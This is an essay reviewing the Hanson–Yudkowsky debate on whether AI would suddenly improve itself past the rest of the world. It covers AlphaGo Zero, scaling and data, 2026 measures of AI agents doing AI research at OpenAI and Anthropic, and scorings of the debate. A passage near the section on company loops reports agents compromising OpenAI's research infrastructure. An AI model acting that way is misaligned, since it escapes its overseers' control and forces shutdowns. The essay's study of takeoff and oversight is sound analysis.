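To show how little Cyc understood, Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before, while Cyc might be able to count. Hanson answered that people could not converse either if every word they spoke or heard became a random string. Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees, whose brains are far more sophisticated than Cyc, cannot learn that Paris is the capital of France. Hanson said computers already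 do many things chimpanzees can't. He added that nobody knew which weak ability would lead to stronger ones, and that answering encyclopedia questions might be the best place to start.

Neither program led to the AI systems of 2026. Lenat was right that a lack of knowledge was holding programs back. He thought people would have to type in a great deal of knowledge before a program could learn by reading, but language models learned from text without that step.

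### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Google DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions had studied games between human experts and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both and started with only the rules. At each turn it searched ahead from the network's suggestions, which led to better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to suggest those better moves, which improved the next search. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it was better than any human.

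Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. People had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind's program got better after discarding all of it. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be arguing that this kind of accumulated knowledge would prevent rapid gains. The program was also so simple that DeepMind did not need a market of specialised suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far beyond professionals' reach, without any self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense. He added that he would not have predicted this and would have lost money betting against it.

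Hanson replied that his question was whether one small system could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer scientists already had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists and fitting lines to data. AlphaGo Zero was another such tool, and he saw no reason to think that few more would follow. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and programmers' main difficulty is managing that complexity. He thought that architecture matters much less in such systems than a mass of detail. He acknowledged that neither view was easy to disprove.

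AlphaGo Zero shows that a general method can quickly overtake knowledge that people took centuries to collect. But unlike most other tasks, Go has rules that determine exactly what each move does and who has won, so the program could produce as much perfect practice material as its computing time allowed. Yudkowsky recognised this, and suggested that Hanson's side might now fall back on facts about the world that a machine cannot work out for itself.

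The result also required a lot of hardware. The four specialised chips that Yudkowsky mentions were enough to play a match, but producing millions of training games took many more. Facebook used about 2,000 graphics processors when it reproduced the result in 2018.

One reader found Hanson's model more convincing than Yudkowsky's but was still unsure. The reader said that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

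### One design, human text and a great deal of computing

Language models provide much of that record. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the many techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing one much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. The predictor learns to guess the next piece of text. The same basic design works for law, chemistry and programming, whereas Hanson had expected broad ability to need complicated combinations of tools. Developers also add further training and connect the model to search engines and other software, so the finished products are more complicated than the core model.

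The predictor is of little use without content, however, and Hanson's emphasis on content holds up better. Language models get nearly all their information about the world from what people have written. They also start with symbols as arbitrary as the random strings in Yudkowsky's test, because developers convert text into numbered tokens before training, and they learn how to use each token from the tokens that appear around it. Yudkowsky was right that a list of English sentences is not understanding, but a program can get a surprising amount of understanding from enough of them.

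The need for computing power also fits Hanson's view better. A good desktop computer of 2008 could do perhaps fifty billion arithmetic operations a second. At that rate, training GPT-5 would have taken about forty million years, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the computing used. Yudkowsky's guess could still be right, because it was about how little hardware a mind needs if its designer understands thinking, and running a trained model takes far less computing than training it. But nobody has found such a design, and developers have instead made progress by spending heavily on hardware.

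In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how much of the improvement came from content and how much from design. They trained small models on different combinations of publicly known language-model recipes and public text collections, both from 2019 to 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. The newer text cut the computing needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and the newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold over six years.

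Patel and Han warn against reading this result as a clear win for content. Their largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, millions of times fewer than GPT-5. A small model has little room, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can take in almost anything useful. Many design improvements also kept very large training runs from breaking down, rather than saving computing at a given size, and so made it possible to use far more computing.

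The gain from text also differs from the kind Lenat had in mind, which came from people writing better facts. Here, people collected more of the internet and trained programs to pick out the pages that improved a model's results. Patel and Han report a remark by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that an automated researcher could make much of this progress by testing one collection of text against another. Such content therefore protects less against a foom than Hanson's examples did, though every test still uses computing power.

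### Spending the interest or reinvesting it

Even if AI can do some of the research, its help may or may not compound. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference in "Sustained Strong Recursion", a post from early December 2008, with a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. After hearing about compound interest, the friend buys a bond that pays $500 a year, spends that too, and announces that he is using the power of recursion. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there.

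Chip engineers in 2008 were in a similar position. They used computers to design faster computers, but their brains did not speed up with each new chip. If the engineers were programs running on the chips, and each doubling of speed took them 18 months of their own time, the first doubling would take 18 calendar months, the second nine, and the third four and a half. All the doublings would fit within three years unless something else, such as building the factories, held them up.

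In his 2013 report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", Yudkowsky called the general question "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A mind can put its work into getting more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms, each of which lets it do more work, and the question is how much more. He proposed that people on each side write down the return curves they believe in, then check which curves are compatible with the evolution of human brains, the history of computer chips and the progress of chess programs. This moved him closer to Hanson's way of working, because it required numerical claims that could turn out to be wrong.

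Economists and AI researchers have since tried to supply them. In 2025 the research group Forethought published a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson on whether AI that improves its own software could set off an explosion without any new chips. They measured the return as

return = doublings of software efficiency ÷ doublings of total research effort to date

Ord writes this return as λ/β, where λ is the benefit of adding researchers and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, each doubling takes less time than the last if the return is above 1, and more time if it is below 1.

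Later that year Davidson and Tom Houlden gave a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows what this range implies if the first doubling after full automation takes two months, λ is 0.6, the stock of computers stays fixed and efficiency has no upper limit.

| Return | Second doubling | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.7 months | 98 years |
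| 1.2 | 1.9 months | 15 months |
| 3.6 | 1.5 months | 7 months |

We therefore cannot tell from these estimates whether there would be an explosion, but the central figure is above 1, which suggests that one is a real possibility. Davidson and Houlden thought there was about a 60% chance that such a process would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. The figures for the return come largely from the record of human researchers in fields such as computer vision. An AI workforce might find different improvements, or exhaust the easy ones sooner.

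The formula also implies that adding researchers always speeds up research. But AI researchers have to run experiments, and experiments need chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this in 2025 with data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, researchers could make up for a shortage of computing, so a million extra AI researchers would speed up research greatly. In another, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments that matter, they could not, and many of the extra researchers would be waiting for computing time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026) returns to whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

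### How much of the research AI does

By 2026, AI was doing enough of the work of improving AI for developers to start measuring it. The fullest figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000. Attendance fell at several teams' regular sessions for helping colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

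The hours an agent works are a poor guide to the value of its work, because it can spend all night on something a good researcher would have dropped. In the preceding six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' completed tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

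Anthropic measures how much of its AI R&D work Claude leads. The company put the share at 26% for September, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how far AI is building its own successor, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes.

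If AI did 26% of research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To make it ten times faster, AI would have to do 90% of the work. Yudkowsky used the same arithmetic to explain why Engelbart's tools had not taken off. But AI can also speed up the work that people lead. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic assumptions, this figure implies coding agents alone had more than doubled what an individual researcher could achieve.

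METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data from Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees to assess the company's overall pace. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. On that estimate, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

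The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers, so readers cannot check it. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

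*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, offers another explanation, which doesn't depend on AI speeding up AI research. In 2024 OpenAI began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before answering, and its progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed. Nobody credited coding agents with that, because they were not good enough yet. Anthropic's rate of progress doubled in late 2025, perhaps because it was getting the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later. The lower figure of 1.4 for the industry fits this explanation, since a company that is catching up speeds up more than the leaders do.

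### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's own data gave a more dramatic result in November. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

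This change is striking because a further fall in loss usually takes much more computing than the one before. It is also close to the core of what Pachocki thinks drives modern AI. If research by AI on AI is starting to produce gains anywhere, one would hope to see them here.

But the sevenfold figure partly reflects how slow the earlier years were. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's data show little difference between the pretraining of GPT-4 and that of GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,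 had described the model from around the time of the break as the result of two years of research. gw's explanation accounts for both the slow years and the sudden fall, though the evidence for it is circumstantial.

The measurement also has weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period, and readers have worried that the data may not correct for this. The code sample is small, and Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning entirely, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which made the company's loss curve public.

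Both alternative explanations, for Anthropic's pace and for OpenAI's loss, describe a single step up to a faster but steady rate, like the one-time rise in income of the friend with the bond. With strong feedback, the rate would keep rising, because better models would speed up the research that produces the next ones. Less than a year of data after the break is too little to distinguish these patterns. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's AI leads its research by the middle of 2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. If that happens, the two patterns should soon look very different.

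### A loop that runs through a company

At present, the system that improves itself is a company. AI agents write code and run experiments, people choose among the results, and months later a training run on many thousands of purchased chips produces a new model. The model that helped with this work does not change while it works, whereas the AI in Yudkowsky's example rewrites its own memory before the next task. The nearest equivalent to that AI in 2026 is a research department that gets better AI assistants a few times a year.

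This is closer to Hanson's imaginary company UberTool than to either man's picture of machine intelligence. Yudkowsky expected UberTool to fail because such a company makes only a tiny part of the progress it uses. That part is now much larger, though still far from all of it. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the work that is hardest to automate, and expects that work to become the main constraint. It also says that computing power may become a tighter limit as other obstacles disappear.

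Events in the summer of 2026 showed how much the loop depends on people, who can switch it off. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the system that its training runs depended on, and reinforcement learning dropped sharply. In August the company further restricted its Astra models because they might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. Over the next week, researchers cut the computing they gave to Astra models by 59%. The chips were too valuable to leave idle, so the researchers moved most of that computing to other models, and the total hardly changed.

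A company-wide loop could still lead to runaway improvement. The formula for returns doesn't require the researchers to be a single mind, and thousands of copies of one model may work just as well. But outsiders would have more chances to copy, sell to or interrupt such a loop than they would with an AI that thinks alone. The loop would come much closer to Yudkowsky's version if agents also chose what to work on and needed few new chips to carry out their choices. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and even that system would work under human supervision.

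## Who was judged to have won, and how

By 2026 neither man's forecast had come true as he described it, so anyone who names a winner has to decide what counts as winning. Since 2011, people have counted votes, compared arguments, or checked the predictions in the text, and they have not agreed on the winner.

### The audience at Jane Street

In June 2011, the audience at Jane Street Capital voted twice on whether the pioneers of machine intelligence would soon gain a larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint the result.

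| | For (Yudkowsky) | Against (Hanson) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| After | 32 | 33 | 65 |

The moderator declared Hanson the winner because he had lost 7 votes while Yudkowsky had lost 13, so 20 fewer people took a side than before the debate. "Good," Hanson said. "You should be undecided." The moderator called the tally "highly unscientific", and Hanson wrote a few days later that it probably revealed little about him, because people who defend unusual views usually gain ground in such votes. He had also "won" a debate against the economist Bryan Caplan by narrowing a 42–10 deficit to 25–20.

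The motion also required less than a foom. A company that built the first capable AI, sold it for ten years and ended up owning a third of the world's wealth would have made the motion true, even though it grew by trading with customers and suppliers, much as Hanson described.

### Readers of the book

Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for the e-book in January 2013, named no winner and wrote that the two men "fail to reach agreement". His summary is careful, but it begins its account of the arguments with optimisation power, a concept that Hanson considered untested. It also gives "more than 10%" as Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of a foom, but the number was Hanson's guess at what Yudkowsky thought.

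In October 2013 Haggstrom wrote that he did not know who was right and that both might be badly wrong. He still found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing through most of the book, because Yudkowsky reasoned from causes while Hanson mostly extended past trends. As a statistician, Haggstrom thought there were too few jumps in growth to extend and too little explanation of why the pattern should continue.

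Haggstrom had doubts about Yudkowsky too. The dialogue in which a sceptic fails to foresee human intelligence reminded him of cranks who point out that people also laughed at Galileo. He was also unsure whether Yudkowsky had dealt with the example of Engelbart's tools. If writing takes up 2% of research and the thinking inside an AI takes up 90%, a perfect word processor would make research only 1.02 times as fast, and an AI that thought instantly would make it only ten times as fast. Yudkowsky could answer that a clever enough AI would speed up the other 10% as well, but Haggstrom asked why the same answer would not work for the word processor.

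Bryan Caplan responded on the economics site Econlib in September 2013. He agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it ever came, would come gradually and in many places, but he was surprised that Hanson took the idea seriously. He argued that clever adults do not get cleverer with age, even if they spend their lives studying intelligence, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. Readers replied that people cannot edit their brains the way a program can edit its code, and that a process may level off far above human ability. Caplan's rule was "I'll believe it when I see it." Someone following that rule would not have foreseen farming or industry, so Caplan supported Hanson while rejecting his method.

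### What the two men said of themselves

Hanson restated his case twice after the Jane Street debate. In July 2011 he listed reasons to think that powerful insights into the design of minds are rare. One of them, that AI mostly succeeds "when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously", was a good forecast. The next year AlexNet, a neural network trained on graphics processors, started the rise of deep learning.

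In February 2013 Hanson denied Yudkowsky's complaint that he treated farming and industry as his "one true analogy". He granted that the ability of AIs to redesign themselves would be a new factor in growth. But he argued that many dozens of such factors had come and gone over the last few million years, while growth had greatly and lastingly sped up only three times. If there had been sixty factors, for example, one in twenty would have led to a jump. He thought one more would probably not produce a foom unless there was a special reason to single out self-redesign. Yudkowsky believed he had given such a reason, so the argument would not have moved him.

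Hanson later treated AlphaGo Zero as very weak evidence against his view, and he was still debating the risks of AI in 2024, with Liron Shapira.

Yudkowsky claimed victory more openly. He did so in 2017, citing AlphaGo Zero, and in late 2021 he said that events since the debate had supported his position better than Hanson's. He placed the two positions on a line and said that reality lay beyond his own, on the side farther from Hanson's. His main evidence was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which was simpler in design and handled a wider range of subjects than he had expected. He said Hanson had thought that developers would need to train many separate skills, and he recalled telling Hanson that people design cars although their brains have no special region for it.

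The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn checked this in June 2023, in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. A search of the e-book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" did not find the argument. The nearest passage is Yudkowsky's comparison with an economy that can make only toasters. That comparison implies that a capable AI will be broad, but not that its design will be simple.

The outcome also doesn't fit neatly on a single line between the two positions. GPT-3's design worked more widely than Yudkowsky had argued a single design could, but it needed an enormous amount of computing, which was closer to what Hanson had expected. By his own account, Yudkowsky had been wrong about part of the story he told Hanson. He was surprised by how fast such systems improved with more computing. They had become far more capable without improving themselves, and he now thought it more plausible that AI might spend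 some time at an interesting level before any foom began.

### Two verdicts from 2022

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander judged Hanson's position less relevant than it had been in 2008, because machine learning had advanced much faster than brain emulation. He thought Paul Christiano had taken over from Hanson in arguing for gradual change.

This is fair to the emulation scenario. But Hanson's argument that improvements leak between competitors does not require copied brains, and it has since been tested on ordinary AI companies. Hanson expected the next growth mode to take over within about five years, though Alexander also described him as expecting a gradual revolution over decades or centuries. A reader who thinks Hanson expected slow change will judge him on speed, where he and Yudkowsky were fairly close, and overlook their dispute about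 whether one project would get far ahead of the rest.

Alexander did think one of Yudkowsky's main arguments had been weakened. Christiano had answered the comparison between chimpanzees and humans by pointing out that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. Large, easy gains in those abilities could therefore build up until evolution happened to find them. Alexander likened this to a company that makes brilliant products for years but forgets to sell them, then opens a sales department. AI companies want useful machines, so they are unlikely to leave such gains unused. Alexander said this argument had persuaded him not to put much weight on the comparison.

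Ben Garfinkel, who had earlier questioned the evidence for accelerating growth, asked in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) how far people should trust Yudkowsky's estimates of the danger from AI. He listed six examples that he thought showed a habit of dramatic overconfidence, the third of which was the debate with Hanson. Garfinkel wrote that Hanson's side seemed to fit the past decade's progress better, because computing power and data had been central to that progress.

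Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had given weak reasons for such an extreme forecast. Yudkowsky had argued, for instance, that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so the brain's design cannot be very complicated. Garfinkel replied that ten million lines of code might well be enough to specify a human-level system, but that computing power could still be the main obstacle to building one.

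Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked the examples. In footnotes he conceded that Hanson had been wrong to praise Cyc and that Yudkowsky had been more reasonable than Hanson in some other respects. He also qualified the most striking charge, that Yudkowsky thought output might grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week. Hanson had brought up that figure, and Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right" except at the very end, after some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point and then a hundredfold to millionfold improvement before nanotechnology.

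One reader objected that sudden, local progress was still possible, so Garfinkel could not count it as a failed prediction. Garfinkel had classed the example as "somewhat disputable", and he later explained that his claim was about confidence. He thought the arguments available in the 2000s had too many gaps for anyone to be nearly certain of a fast takeoff, which could be true even if one happens.

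### 1a3orn's scoring

1a3orn made the most careful attempt to score the debate. To avoid cherry-picking quotations from two long careers, 1a3orn used only the e-book, which covers 2008 to 2013. 1a3orn scored only predictions on which strong evidence had since emerged, and mostly chose ones that the speaker had made more than once. 1a3orn skimmed the chapters on the origin of life and the morality of taking over the world, and warned that some predictions might be missing.

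1a3orn decided each case by asking who would have been more surprised by what happened, someone who had believed Hanson or someone who had believed Yudkowsky. The table states each prediction from Yudkowsky's side of the argument.

| Yudkowsky's side | Winner | Main reason given in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky | The best systems have no use for Cyc's facts |
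| AI will come before emulations | Yudkowsky, by a little | AI was well on its way, and emulations were as distant as in 2008 |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they know | Hanson | Developers reuse and combine parts of trained networks |
| Improvements to one AI will seldom help another | Hanson | A better transformer helps with speech, text and images alike |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Nearly all progress since 2012 had depended on more computing |
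| An AI can do without most human knowledge | Unclear | AlphaGo Zero discarded it, but language models depend on it |
| A few insights, or a simple design, will be enough | Unclear | The answer depends on how one reads the claim |

It is better to judge forecasters by how much the outcome should have surprised them than by whether they were right, because this takes account of how confident they were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2008 a follower of Hanson gave AI a 45% chance of arriving before emulations, and a follower of Yudkowsky gave it 75%. AI's arriving first would then favour Yudkowsky by 75 to 45, or about 1.7 to 1. If the same two people had given 60% and 15% to progress depending on vast amounts of computing, that outcome would favour Hanson by 4 to 1. Together the two outcomes would favour Hanson by 2.4 to 1, even though each side was right once. 1a3orn gave no such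 numbers, but reasoned this way about emulations, where Hanson had leaned only slightly towards the losing side.

Cyc was a clearer loss for Hanson. In 2008 he wrote that if knowledge mattered anywhere near as much as Lenat thought, he would expect serious AI projects to import what Cyc knew, but no leading system needed to. By 2011 he allowed that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind. Cyc's owner still has customers and advertises that they can audit its reasoning, so a determined defender could say that Cyc may yet succeed. 1a3orn thought this logically possible but still gave Yudkowsky the point, because the years since 2008 would have astonished anyone who had relied on Cyc.

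1a3orn observed that even a thrifty AI start-up in 2023 needed a computer that would have been the most powerful in the world in 2008. Yudkowsky attributed this need to researchers' own limitations rather than to anything in computer science. He may be right, but anyone who had believed him in 2008 would still have been very surprised by the following decade.

The verdict on the last two items depends heavily on wording. On human knowledge, 1a3orn pointed out that the paper on PaLM 2, a Google language model, lists 18 people as having worked on data, more than it lists for architecture. Hanson's emphasis on human knowledge looks good if such models lead to general AI, but Yudkowsky's confidence that AI can do without it looks better if programs like AlphaGo Zero lead there instead. On insights, OpenAI's Sam Altman had described GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways, which fits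 Hanson's view, though both models are mostly one large network of a fairly simple kind, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest.

Overall, 1a3orn put Hanson a little ahead, and thought reasonable people could say anything from a draw to a clear win for him. In 1a3orn's view, Hanson had correctly predicted from ordinary economics that AI designs would converge and that rivals would benefit from each other's advances, while Yudkowsky had wrongly argued from human evolution and skull sizes that hardware would matter little. 1a3orn took this as some support for Hanson's rule that people should rely on ideas that have already made successful predictions. But Hanson had also trusted the lesson an experienced AI researcher drew from his own work, which led him to favor Cyc.

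### What readers disputed

Readers disagreed with several of the judgments. One would have given Yudkowsky the item on exchanging knowledge, because developers mostly train each new system from scratch and discard the old one. This reader thought even a casual observer would be surprised by how much they discard.

Another reader thought 1a3orn had misunderstood the item on improvements. Yudkowsky was writing about changes an AI makes to its own code, whereas 1a3orn's evidence was about human researchers publishing a better version of the transformer. This is a good objection, since nobody in 2023 had an AI that redesigned itself, and so nobody could tell whether such changes would spread.

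On computing, one reader imagined sending either modern chips or modern research papers back to 2008. The reader thought that people given the chips might eventually have invented today's methods, but that people given the papers would have made rapid progress on the hardware they had, and bought more once they knew what to do with it. Someone else pointed out that a laptop can run a language model, although training one takes far more computing power. 1a3orn answered that the models small enough for a laptop were much stupider than the best ones, could not keep learning, and ran on hardware from 2023, not on the 2008 desktop in Yudkowsky's guess.

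Perhaps the most damaging complaint was that 1a3orn had been too kind to Hanson. According to this complaint, Hanson admired Cyc because he expected intelligence to need custom engineering for a great many separate skills, so he should also have predicted that deep learning would fail. 1a3orn's list tests Hanson's view of Cyc but not the general idea behind it.

The reader who disputed the item on exchanging knowledge also offered a different list, though this reader thought it too early to settle most of the questions. On this list, Yudkowsky had been basically right, and Hanson badly wrong, about short timelines and very general designs. The reverse was true of the importance of computing, massive capital investment, and large projects that sell their output to the world.

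The debate itself offers little basis for giving Yudkowsky the point on short timelines. In the e-book he says of the arrival of machine intelligence, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either," and Hanson recorded their agreement that past progress did not strongly suggest it would come in the next few decades. The reader who gave Yudkowsky the point may have been crediting him with what he said later.

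### How the weights pick the winner

The next table starts with the five items on which 1a3orn named a winner, counting one point for each, and then shows the score under different rules.

| Rule | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Five items, one point each | 2 | 3 |
| Computing counts double | 2 | 4 |
| The two items on sharing count as one | 2 | 2 |
| The two items on sharing count as one, and Cyc counts double | 3 | 2 |
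| Five items, plus short timelines, general designs, capital and large projects | 4 | 5 |
| The same nine, with the exchange of knowledge given to Yudkowsky | 5 | 4 |
| The same nine, plus human knowledge, which the reader gave to Hanson | 5 | 5 |

Each of these rules is defensible. 1a3orn wrote that the question about improvements "mirrors" the one about knowledge, which is a reason to merge them, and that computing should count for somewhat more than Cyc. The last two rows follow the opinions of the reader who proposed the extra items. The facts stay the same, but the result goes from a two-point win for Hanson to a one-point win for Yudkowsky.

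A later reviewer of 1a3orn's post drew a harsher conclusion. The reviewer described writing things that later readers will take for correct predictions as the skill of astrologers, whereas forecasters say what will happen in terms that other people can check. The reviewer suggested that a prediction may have been astrology if people still argue about how to score it after its time is up. That is too severe for the items on Cyc and emulations, about which hardly anyone disagrees, but it fits the item on insights quite well.

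### The claim that nobody has scored

Hanson and Yudkowsky set out to argue about the prediction that one AI would suddenly improve itself past everyone else, which is not among these items. Yudkowsky expected this to happen once an AI could do most of the work of AI research. He wrote in 2021 that his story looked much like business as usual until then. Hanson also expected business as usual, so its continuation up to 2026 does little to show which of them was right.

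The absence of a foom by the end of 2026 would be only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view. Suppose someone in 2008 gave that view a 30% chance of being right, and thought that if it was right there was a 10% chance of a foom before the end of 2026. If there is none by then, the 30% should fall to about 28%. It would fall much further only if Yudkowsky's view had made an early foom likely, and in 2008 he declined to name a decade.

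The items people have scored concern conditions that make a foom easier or harder. If AI needs huge amounts of computing power, a small team in a basement is unlikely to set one off. If rivals can copy improvements, a lead is harder to keep. Hanson's wins on these items are therefore some evidence against a foom, especially the early version of the story, with a few programmers and an ordinary computer. They are weaker evidence against a foom at a large company whose AI takes over its research, because such a company already has the chips and may be able to keep its discoveries secret.

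Informed people still think that event is in the future. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how expected timelines to human-level AI shortened after OpenAI announced its first reasoning models in late 2024, then lengthened again in the second half of 2025. In early 2026, many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion.

1a3orn's list omits one prediction in the e-book that comes closer to the central claim. Yudkowsky said in 2008 that it would count somewhat against him if programmers pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability. Developers have since done something very similar. They have released a series of models, each somewhat better than the last, and the latest are well past the average person at much mental work. By his own standard, this should count somewhat against Yudkowsky. He came close to saying so in 2021, when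 he accepted that AI might remain at an interesting level for some time before a foom.

### The calls of 2023 in the light of 2026

The two judgments in Yudkowsky's favour look even better supported now. AI does a measurable part of the research at the leading laboratories, Cyc did not contribute to that progress, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

Hanson's win on shared improvements has also held up so far, since followers have stayed only months behind the leaders. But similar budgets may partly explain this, and the leaders have become more secretive, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's review suggest.

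The judgment about exchanging knowledge was the weakest of the three in 2023 and has since become more complicated. Distillation supports Hanson, but the model that learns from another still has to be trained, and developers have begun to defend their models against distillation. Yudkowsky was wrong that different private languages would isolate AIs from each other, though he was right that nobody would simply plug one mind's knowledge into another.

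Later evidence also complicates the verdict on computing. Companies have spent far more on chips than almost anyone imagined in 2008, strengthening Hanson's case for capital and large projects. But better methods and data have quickly made each level of ability cheaper to reach, as Patel and Han's tests and Moonshot's models suggest. Yudkowsky still loses on this point, but by somewhat less than in 2023.

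The evidence on how much machine intelligence depends on human knowledge is still unclear, but it has shifted slightly towards Yudkowsky's view. Since 2024, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and learning from the results. This is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned, by playing games against itself, than to learning from text. But the models still start by training on human text, and nobody has built a comparably general model without it.

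### Choosing what to count

Anyone who scores the debate from a list of items also adopts part of the framing behind it. For example, several AI companies are close together at the front, use much the same basic design, spend enormous sums on computing, and sold their products to the public long before any of them could have taken over the world. Someone who listed these four facts would conclude that Hanson had won easily.

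These facts about minds, by contrast, all favor Yudkowsky. The first broadly capable machines were not copies of human brains. A single design learned law, chemistry and programming. A program given no human examples overtook the best Go players within three days, while decades of typing in facts led nowhere.

Testable predictions are easier to list for Hanson than for Yudkowsky. An economy has prices, budgets and competitors at every stage, so some part of Hanson's account can be checked in any year. Yudkowsky was mainly interested in what happens when a mind crosses a threshold, and offered much less to check before then. A scorer who includes only questions with clear answers will therefore tend to include more that suit Hanson's account. 1a3orn dropped a planned section of suggestive evidence to avoid steering the result, but could score only predictions that could already be judged.

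Yudkowsky is partly responsible for this, though his supporters could call it unfair. In 2021 he and Christiano tried to find something to bet on. Christiano offered to bet on almost any measurable trend, including AI profits and the size of particular laboratories. Yudkowsky replied that he cared much less than Christiano about quantities like investment in Intel. Christiano answered that if they really expected the same things to happen over the next five years, Yudkowsky should not later claim that those years had supported his view. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's claims about his debate with Hanson.

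Christiano and Yudkowsky did manage to bet on when an AI would do well enough at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A reader who later reviewed the exchange thought Christiano came out slightly ahead, because he had expected more investment and revenue before human-level AI and smoother improvement in programming, but gave the Olympiad bet to Yudkowsky.
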